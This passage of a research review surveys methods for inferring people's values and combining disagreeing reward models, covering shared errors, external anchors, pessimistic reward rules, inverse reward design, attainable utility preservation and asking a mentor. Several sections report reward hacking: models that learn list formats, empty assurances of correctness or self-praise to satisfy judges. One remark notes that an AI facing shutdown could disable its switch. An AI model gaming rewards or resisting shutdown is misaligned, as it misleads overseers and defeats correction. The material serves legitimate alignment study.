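This was a favourable test because the gold model defined the right answer and the label errors were random, so the labels contained no systematic human bias for all five models to learn.

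Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Disagreement therefore revealed some faults that accuracy on familiar data did not.

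Combining the reward models also helped. On a summarisation task with the largest models, responses picked by a single reward model beat those from the original system 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Combining five models from different pretraining runs raised this to 90%, compared with 87.3% for five from the same run.

But some forms of reward hacking persisted because all five models rewarded them. A chatbot trained on their combined score wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected. On one task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source text. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a system towards responses so unlike the original data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

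In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions, using two judges to score its responses. Averaging the judges' scores gave a test score of 0.307, below the 0.339 achieved with the best single judge. When the researchers also ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most, the test score rose to 0.347. Liu and colleagues accept that biases shared by the judges remain. The final test was itself graded by a language model, so any bias that model shared with the training judges could have counted as an improvement.

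In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it when evaluators judged its answer correct. When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer must be right. Adding evaluators based on three other language models made the reward steadier, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

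Shared errors can also affect a whole category of questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and used other language models to judge the responses. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. One model answered 12 such questions correctly during training, out of 750 training questions in total, and its judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before.

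When a judge from one of four companies or research groups rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges still led the two models that Yue and Vance trained to refuse questions about 85% and 95% of these capitals. The models' overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal this problem, because models trained with equally strict but random rejections refused just as often, but on different questions.

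### External anchors

An external anchor is a check that doesn't share the methods' sources of error. For Alice, it could be a new allergy test. If the test shows that she can safely eat cake, the AI has evidence for the second hypothesis. It could never have got this evidence by comparing the three scores.

A small share of reliable answers may be enough in some settings. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their experiment with the model as its own evaluator, but revealed the correct answer during evaluation for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they revealed 10% of the answers and fell only slightly when they revealed 1%. But school mathematics has undisputed answers, and a similar share of reliable answers about values would be much harder to obtain.

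The choice of questions also matters. Yue and Vance's models continued to name the capitals of present-day countries while refusing to name those of former states. A set of known answers that covered only present-day countries would have missed the problem. Similarly, checking an AI's model of someone's values on food and money may miss an error about religion that the methods share.

Anchors also contain errors. Suppose Alice's three methods score toast at 8, 9 and 7, its true value is 8, and an anchor puts it at 5. Measured against the anchor, the methods' errors are +3, +4 and +2, which looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in an anchor adds its full variance to the apparent shared error. If the real shared error has a variance of 4 and the anchor's noise has a variance of 9, the AI will estimate the shared error's variance as 13.

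A second anchor can correct for the noise in the first. For each option, the AI measures the methods' average error against each anchor separately, multiplies the two results, and averages the products over many options. If the anchors' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the methods' errors, the noise cancels and the result is 4. If both anchors are relatives who have heard about Alice's allergy for years, their errors are not independent and the correction fails.

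This is difficult to do in practice. When Afrin and Shihab used two language-based reward models as anchors, the anchors' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which are closer to questions about values. They also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error for mathematics problems, but they used only 80 pairs of answers and estimate that a useful result would take about 100,000.

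Values have no answer key, but each source of shared error suggests a possible check:

| Source of shared error | Possible anchor | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief | A direct measurement, such as a blood pressure reading | It corrects the fact but doesn't show how much the person cares about it |
| Manipulation | Views recorded beforehand, or the person's views once they know about it | The person may have changed their mind for good reasons, or the influence may persist |
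| Deprivation | The choices of similar people who have lived both with and without the thing in question | These people may have different values |
| A missing feature | Complaints about outcomes in people's own words | People complain only about what they notice |
| One language model | A person who interprets a sample of the same evidence | The evidence itself may be misleading |

Each of these depends on a normative assumption, such as that people's views count for more after they learn about a manipulation than before. Developers could also use judgements that almost everyone accepts, such as that people don't want to be poisoned. These are probably the safest anchors, but they concern easy questions, on which the methods are least likely to be wrong.

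### Methods built on different mechanisms

Comparing methods helps most when they differ in whatever causes the error. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results by varying the pretraining run than by varying only the fine-tuning, because models from the same run shared more errors. Christian and colleagues' results suggest using different base models as well. For example, an AI could interpret the same statements with a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based one. A difference between the results might reveal a bias towards achievement or relationships.

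Different base models can still share a bias, as Yue and Vance's judges did. The AI could go further and use a language model for only one of the methods. For example, it could estimate values from purchases with a fixed formula, have people interpret the statements, and use the language model only to simulate reflection. A bias in the language model could then affect only one of the three results.

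Even this wouldn't help with Alice's supposed allergy, because her false belief affects the evidence before any method processes it. The AI would again need an external anchor, in this case evidence that doesn't depend on what she believes.

### Planting errors to see how many are caught

Developers can also test their checks by planting errors and counting how many the checks detect. Suppose they plant 20 errors and detect 12, or 60%. If the same checks also detect 30 real errors, a simple estimate is that there are 30/0.6 = 50 real errors, so 20 remain undetected. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%, which puts the total between roughly 37 and 83. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as easy to detect as real ones.

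To test how well a comparison of the methods detects shared errors, developers have to corrupt something that all the methods use, such as a simulated person's medical record or the language model that interprets all the evidence. If they corrupt only the method that uses Alice's statements, they will learn only how well the comparison detects an error in one method.

Yue and Vance planted an error of this kind to find out what had caused their models' refusals. They copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 former-state capitals. The trained model refused to answer 5% of the questions about other former-state capitals it had known when the copied verdicts accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when they rejected all 12. Developers could use such a test to check whether their monitoring would detect the loss of a whole category.

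Researchers can also use planted errors to compare ways of detecting bias. Christian and colleagues trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words associated with authority, then tested which of several measures best recovered those words. The best one compared how likely the two models were to use each word, and gave more weight to words that at least one was likely to use.

Some planted errors have no visible effect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models on two datasets with judges biased towards certain words, formats, tones or self-praise. The models learned to exploit the word and self-praise biases on both datasets, but did not exploit the tone bias on one dataset or the format bias on the other. Exploitation also began at widely varying times, so a short test could miss an error that would matter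 later. Some of the affected models' scores on general tests fell only slightly, which would make the problem harder to notice.

Researchers can plant false beliefs in simulated people without harming anyone, but a simulation may leave out the mechanism that misleads real people. Experiments by Strandberg and colleagues suggest that planting false beliefs in real people could permanently change the values that researchers are trying to measure.

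## Acting cautiously while the methods diverge

An AI often has to act before anyone knows which method is wrong. It can still try to limit harm, whichever value model turns out to be right. There are several rules for doing this, and they can lead to different choices from the same scores.

### Rules for choosing a plan

Suppose an assistant can carry out plan A, B or D for someone, or do nothing. Three methods score each plan by how much better or worse it would be than doing nothing. A plan's regret under one method is how far its score falls below that method's highest score, and the table shows each plan's largest regret across the three methods.

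| | Behaviour | Statements | Reflection | Average | Worst score | Largest regret | Methods that prefer it to doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 8 | −20 | −0.7 | −20 | 26 | 2 of 3 |
| Plan B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 | 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Plan D | 9 | −2 | 6 | 4.3 | −2 | 10 | 2 of 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

An AI that ranks plans by their average score chooses D. D has the highest expected score if each method is equally likely to be right, but according to the person's own statements, it would leave them worse off. An AI that ranks plans by their lowest score chooses B, which scores about 0.7 points less on average but which every method rates above doing nothing.

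Voting gives different results again. If two thirds of the methods must support a plan, A passes despite its score of −20, because a vote records only that reflection counts against the plan, not how strongly. B and D also pass, so the AI needs a further rule to choose among the three. A vote for the best plan would pick A, which two of the three methods rank first. If all the methods must support a plan, only B passes.

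Manheim's moral congress, in which an action needs a supermajority, lies between these extremes. It is less likely than a unanimity rule to block every action. If each method approves a good plan 90% of the time and the methods' errors are independent, three methods will all approve it 73% of the time, and ten methods only 35%. At least two of three will approve it 97% of the time, and at least seven of ten 99%. But if behaviour and statements share an error, they can outvote reflection when reflection alone is right, as may be the case with A. Designers could add a limit, such as no score below −5, which would exclude A and keep B and D, but they would have to justify it.

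Like unanimity, the worst-case rule lets one faulty method block every plan. If a fault made the reflection method score B at −1 instead of 3, every plan would have a negative worst score, and the AI would do nothing even though the other two methods rate B at 4.

Doing nothing can also be harmful. If the person needs a prescription renewed today, an assistant that waits makes a serious mistake. The table doesn't show this harm because it scores each plan relative to doing nothing, which therefore always gets zero. Without plan B, an AI following the worst-case rule would do nothing, even though D would be 9 points better for the person according to their behaviour and 6 points better according to reflection. An AI that minimises the largest regret counts such missed benefits as losses. It still chooses B when B is available, but without B, doing nothing and D both have a largest regret of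 10, so it doesn't favour doing nothing.

### Pessimism in reward learning

Developers who train language models with several reward models have to make the same choice. The earlier experiments on reward hacking compared averaging the scores with more cautious rules such as taking the lowest. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these are versions of one formula:

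cautious score = −T × ln(average of exp(−r/T))

Here r is the score from each model and T is a positive number that sets how cautious the rule is. The formula comes from imagining an opponent who can make the low scores more probable, but faces a penalty, scaled by T, for moving away from the AI's actual beliefs. When T is very large, the opponent can change almost nothing and the result is close to the average score. When T is close to 0, the opponent can put nearly all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is close to that score.

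In the table, with T at 100, D scores 4.2 and B scores 3.7, so the AI chooses D. Lowering T to 10 reduces D's score to 3.2 and leaves B's at about 3.7, so the AI chooses B instead. The scores alone don't determine the right value of T.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula simplifies to the average minus the variance divided by 2T. This explains a third common rule, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The simplified formula can be far too cautious when the scores are not normally distributed. Suppose a plan scores 5, 5 and 14, for an average of 8 and a variance of 18. If T is 1, the simplified formula gives 8 − 9 = −1, which is worse than doing nothing, although every method gives the plan at least 5. The full formula avoids this error because its result is never below the lowest score.

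Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the simplified version for small groups of models, which contain too little information to estimate the shape of the distribution. They calculate that even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71% with five models, and the same formula gives 100% with three. An AI with three value-inference methods would therefore have only a rough idea of how large a penalty to apply.

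Worst-case rules remain in use. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines several models by optimising the lowest reward that any of them implies.

Developers can also make a single reward model pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, repeatedly picked the responses that a reward model scored highest, then adjusted the model to lower those scores relative to ordinary responses. The model also had to keep predicting the human preferences in its training data, which stopped it from marking everything down. On a summarisation task, the share of the system's summaries that beat human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism makes an AI reject good behaviour because it looks unfamiliar. The preference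 data is also the method's only check, so if people's comparisons are systematically misleading, the pessimistic model will be too.

### Treating a written reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply worst-case planning to a reward function that a designer has written by hand. They treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, not the definition of it. They assume that the written function tends to produce behaviour that is good by the designer's true values in the environments the designer has in mind. A robot should therefore consider that the true reward function could be any that would have led to the same behaviour in those environments.

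Their main example is a robot that has to cross a map to reach a target. The designer expects only dirt and grass, so the designer's reward function doesn't account for lava. Because the training map has no lava, the robot cannot tell from the designer's choices whether lava is good or bad. Suppose it considers weights of −5, 0 and 5 for a square of lava, and a shortcut across one square saves 3 points. Averaged over the three weights, the shortcut gains 3 points, but in the worst case it loses 2, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around the lava.

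Another of their experiments is closer to a comparison of methods. The robot has two sensors that always agree in training about which squares are dirt, grass or the target. On the test map, one sensor classifies lava as the target and the other classifies it as grass. A robot that follows the written function literally may head for the lava, because that function happens to rely on the first sensor. The cautious robot accounts for the fact that the designer could equally well have relied on the other sensor, so it goes to a square that both sensors classify as the target.

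The cautious robot avoided lava reliably when its features identified the terrain directly. It did worse when the designer's reward function was based on the output of a classifier trained only on the familiar kinds of terrain. The robot then had to both approximate that function from raw sensor readings and work out which parts of it might be wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a worst-case rule needs a reference point. Suppose the statement method in the table added 6 to all its scores, including the one for doing nothing. Its preferences would be unchanged, but D's worst score would rise from −2 to 4 while B's would stay at 3, so the AI would switch from B to D. The table avoids this by setting doing nothing to 0 for every method. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the best reference point was the average outcome in the training environment, though they expect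 this to depend on the situation. A bad reference point can also give a single reward function a veto. If one action always scores 0, the AI will choose it over an alternative unless every reward function prefers the alternative.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the caution keeping the robot out of lava would also keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be essential.

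### Keeping options open

Worst-case planning treats a small mistake that the AI can undo and a permanent one alike if they have the same score. Yet if the AI will learn more later, permanent mistakes matter more. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore penalise an AI for changing what it could still achieve. They call the method attainable utility preservation. The penalty for taking action a in situation s is

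penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing. Each i is an auxiliary reward function, which the AI doesn't pursue but uses as a test, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward that the AI could still collect by that function after taking the action. The AI then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that, by two auxiliary functions, doing nothing would leave the AI able to collect 10 and 8, and breaking a vase would leave it able to collect 4 and 8. The penalty is 6, and dividing by 18 gives one third, which the AI multiplies by λ and subtracts from its reward.

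The auxiliary functions don't have to resemble what people value. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a small grid world. Many goals depend on the same things, such as having objects intact and within reach, so preserving the ability to pursue a few random goals tends to preserve the ability to pursue the right one too.

The penalty can lead a robot to cause damage if it makes the wrong comparison. For example, a robot might earn a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the present with a world in which the robot never acted, the intact vase counts as a change for as long as it exists. The robot can then collect its reward and avoid further penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Turner and colleagues prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

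The penalties apply to gains in ability as well as losses. An AI that is about to be switched off could keep many options by disabling the switch, and penalising that gain discourages it from doing so. But useful gains are penalised too. A medical robot that stops a patient's bleeding preserves many possibilities that would disappear if it did nothing, so it could face a large penalty for doing the right thing.

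Turner and colleagues tested several versions in five grid worlds, each designed to elicit a different side effect. The full version, which could plan several steps ahead, achieved the best possible outcome in all five. An ordinary AI achieved it in two, and an earlier method that protects the ability to reach different states did so in three.

The penalty can also stop the AI from doing its job. In these worlds, finishing the task earned 1 point but ended the episode, which removed every other option. The scaled penalty was then 1, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the AI never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high λ and lower it until the AI becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) automates this kind of adjustment by making an AI more cautious after each observed failure and less cautious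 otherwise, which only helps with failures that someone can observe.

### Combining two conflicting reward functions

Krasheninnikov and colleagues build on both ideas to handle a conflict between two reward functions, such as one inferred from Alice's statements and one from her behaviour. They replace the pair with a wide range of plausible reward functions, which a cautious AI can use for planning.

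Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources does not produce such a range. Suppose the AI has no other information and assumes that each source reports every weight with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Its combined estimate of a weight is then the average of the two reports, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If one source gives cake a weight of 3 and the other gives it 0, the AI concludes that the weight is 1.5, give or take 0.71. It would reach the same conclusion, with the same uncertainty, if both sources had given it 1.5.

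Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four properties that a better range of reward functions should have:

1. It should cover independent mistakes. If either source may be wrong about any weight, the range should include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other.
2. It should include intermediate trade-offs, because the truth may lie between the two sources.
3. It should be informative. When both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the range should too. If both favour washing dishes with soap, a household robot should not have to ask about soap.
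4. It should be balanced, with the behaviour that each source favours appearing about equally often.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD, mixes behaviour instead of weights. To produce one reward function, it goes through three steps:

1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs in which an AI follows the first source's reward function with probability b and the second's otherwise.
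3. Treat all the runs as the behaviour of one person, and use inverse reinforcement learning to infer that person's reward function.

If b is 0.7, for example, the imaginary cook makes toast in about seven runs out of ten and cake in the other three. The algorithm then searches for a reward function that would lead a noisily rational cook to do the same. Repeating these steps with other values of b produces the range.

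This procedure comes with a guarantee. Let F₁ and F₂ be the average features of the outcomes that the two sources' reward functions lead to. The inference step matches the average features of the simulated runs, so any reward function in the range leads to outcomes with average features αF₁ + (1 − α)F₂, for some α between 0 and 1. If θ is the list of Alice's true weights, the true value of those outcomes is

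α(θ · F₁) + (1 − α)(θ · F₂)

which always lies between the true values of following each source. If following her statements would really be worth 10 to Alice and following her past behaviour would be worth 2, then every reward function in the range is worth between 2 and 10. The AI can't do worse than it would by following the worse of the two sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as the best possible bound for combining reward functions in this way. It is still modest, because if both sources lead to disaster, so may everything in the range. It also applies only in the environment where the AI simulated the runs.

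MIRD satisfies the last two properties on the list but not the first two. In the flight example, one source leads to booking the $9 flight and the other to booking the $1 flight, so every reward function in MIRD's range leads to one of these choices or a mixture of the two. None would reliably lead to booking the $2 flight, which may be the best one for Alice.

A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") does better here. It simulates runs from every combination of the sources' weights. One combination weights a dollar and an hour equally, which leads to the $2 flight. The number of combinations doubles with each weight on which the sources differ, so ten such weights produce 1,024 combinations.

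### The cooking experiment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD, MIRD-IF and five simpler ways to combine reward functions in a small grid world with a kitchen. The AI can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it cannot undo any step.

The AI plans with a modified form of attainable utility preservation that replaces the auxiliary reward functions with ones drawn from the range. The penalty covers only losses of ability and applies to individual actions rather than whole plans. The AI can therefore start a plan with large effects and stop just before the step that would destroy an option.

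In the central test, one source rewards only toast and the other only cake. The sensible course is to make dough, which both dishes need, and then wait. In a simplified version with λ at 1 and no penalty for delay, half the reward functions in the range give toast 1 point and half give cake 1 point. Making dough doesn't reduce the reward the AI can still earn under either half. Making toast has an expected gain of 0.5, but losing the chance to make cake carries an average penalty of 0.5, which leaves a net gain of zero. If the AI waits, it keeps an expected gain of 0.5 with no penalty.

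To make the test harder, Krasheninnikov and colleagues kept the reward for toast at 1 and varied the reward for cake from 0.01 to 0.7. Adding the two reward functions always led the AI to make toast, because the source with the larger numbers outweighed the other. This happened least often with MIRD and MIRD-IF, which are less sensitive to the size of the numbers because they compare what each source would lead an AI to do.

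Sometimes, however, MIRD and MIRD-IF led the AI to do nothing. If every simulated run in a set happened to end in toast, the AI could infer from those runs that the imaginary cook disliked cake and dough. An AI that gave this possibility significant weight would avoid making dough, so chance in the sampling could block a step that both sources supported.

A second test shows a trade-off that no algorithm can avoid. One source gives cake 3 points, the other gives toast 3 points, and both give pasta 1 point. If the AI trusts each source's overall recommendation, pasta is irrelevant and it should make dough. But if the first source is wrong about cake and the second is wrong about toast, pasta is the best dish and the AI should save the flour. MIRD made dough, and MIRD-IF saved the flour. A more informative range of reward functions lets the AI get more done, while a wider range is more likely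 to include the true one. The AI cannot tell from the two scores for each dish which matters more.

When both sources favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1, the AI made cake with every method except the one that multiplies probabilities. That method's estimate was 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which left about a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the AI did not make it.

The setting is a toy one in which the AI knows exactly how its small world works and the reward functions are simple weighted sums. Producing each reward function in the range requires a complete round of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say could take too much computation in realistic environments. They also did not test whether the range helps an AI choose good questions, one of its intended uses. In the kitchen example, the AI makes dough and waits, but nobody tells it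 whether to make cake or toast.

### Asking a person

In active reward learning, an AI chooses the questions that would tell it most about a person's values or most reduce its expected regret. The table of plans shows how much a question can be worth. If each method is equally likely to be right, the AI can expect 4.3 points from D. If it could first find out which method was right, it would choose A in two cases and D in the other, and expect (10 + 8 + 6)/3 = 8 points.

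The AI can gain those 3.7 points without settling the whole disagreement. Behaviour and statements both put A first, so the AI only has to ask about the possible harm that made reflection score A at −20. If the harm is real, the AI chooses D. Otherwise it chooses A. This calculation assumes that one of the methods is right and that the person answers correctly. But the answer is itself a statement, so if the methods diverged because the person's statements are misleading, asking again in the same way may repeat the error.

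Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine asking for help with worst-case planning. Their idealised agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a set share of its beliefs, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models. The agent can also defer to a mentor, who may be a human. To decide whether to defer, it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin.

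Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also, with high probability, never cause a new kind of event before the mentor has. No one could run this agent in practice, because the calculations are intractable in general.

Keeping only the most probable models can stop a single bad method from blocking everything. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. But leaving out improbable models is also risky. Suppose developers gave the behaviour and statement methods in the table a probability of 48% each and reflection 4%. An AI that kept only the most probable methods needed to cover 95% of its beliefs would ignore reflection and choose A, whose worst score under the other two methods is 8.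 If reflection was right to score A at −20, the cautious rule would have chosen the most harmful plan.

Another obstacle to applying Cohen and Hutter's result to human values is that their agent observes its true reward after every action, so experience can correct its beliefs. An AI that infers values observes only what people do and say, and if all its methods misinterpret this evidence, more experience may not help.

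Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why some kind of help is necessary. If one button leads to paradise forever and another to permanent disaster, an AI with no prior knowledge can't learn which is which by experiment, because the first mistake is final. Plaut and colleagues argue that Cohen and Hutter's guarantee is weaker than it looks in such cases, because it compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current situation. After the disaster, every choice is equally bad, so the agent counts as doing as well as anyone could.

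In Plaut and colleagues' own approach, the AI asks a mentor when a situation is unlike those it has seen. They prove that the AI's average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero over time. The AI has to be able to judge which situations are similar, and progress may be extremely slow when situations vary in many ways. Their bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions along which situations differ. Halving the guaranteed average shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

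Frequent questions wear people out, even if they can answer every question well at first. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users to approve its commands, and they approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. Even early in a session, testers missed most of the dangerous commands, refusing about 17%, and this fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most such requests with an automated check, and people may pay more attention to questions about their own lives than to lines of code.

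An AI that asked about every divergence would interrupt the person often. Two methods that are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, disagree on 18% of them. An AI that faces a hundred such questions a day would ask the person about 18 of them, and more than 50 in three days. It should therefore ask only when the answer would change what it does and the difference matters enough to justify the interruption. If two methods value Alice's time at $4 and $9 an hour, but both lead the AI to book the $9 flight, it doesn't need to ask. For small, reversible choices, the AI can act on its best guess and let the person correct it.

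### Caution when the methods agree

All the rules for choosing among the plans in the table fail in the same way when the methods share an error. Suppose all three methods also score a plan C at 12 because of a shared mistake, when its true value is −20. C has the highest average and the highest worst score, no regret and unanimous support. Its scores don't vary, so a penalty for disagreement would be zero. An AI that asks only about divergences would carry out C without asking. This follows from Afrin and Shihab's proof that shared errors cannot be detected from the scores alone.

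Some forms of caution don't depend on disagreement. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a single reward model and penalised unusual responses. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score.

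They tested this by having a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and picking the one with the highest score. On school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers, as the search found more answers that the reward model overrated. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers.

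On a set of varied reasoning problems, accuracy when choosing among 512 answers was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so the penalty only partly made up for the misleading reward model. Yu and colleagues also point out that a method can be too cautious. In their view, an earlier method that kept the choice close to the language model's usual answers was too conservative to benefit from a larger search.

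A check for unusual plans could catch plan C if the methods overrate it because it is unlike anything in their data. The check would not catch an error about something familiar, such as the mistaken belief that Alice is allergic to cake, because Alice eating toast is not unusual.

Attainable utility preservation can still limit the damage, because its penalty applies whether or not the methods agree. How well it protects people depends on which auxiliary functions the AI uses. If they come from the diverging value models, as in the cooking experiment, the AI will protect only options that have value under at least one model, and it may destroy something that both models wrongly leave out. Random functions, like those used by Turner and colleagues, do not contain the methods' mistakes. An AI with such a penalty might still order toast for Alice every day, but it would have a reason not to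 throw away the only copy of her grandmother's cake recipe. She could then still use the recipe if a new test showed that she had never been allergic.
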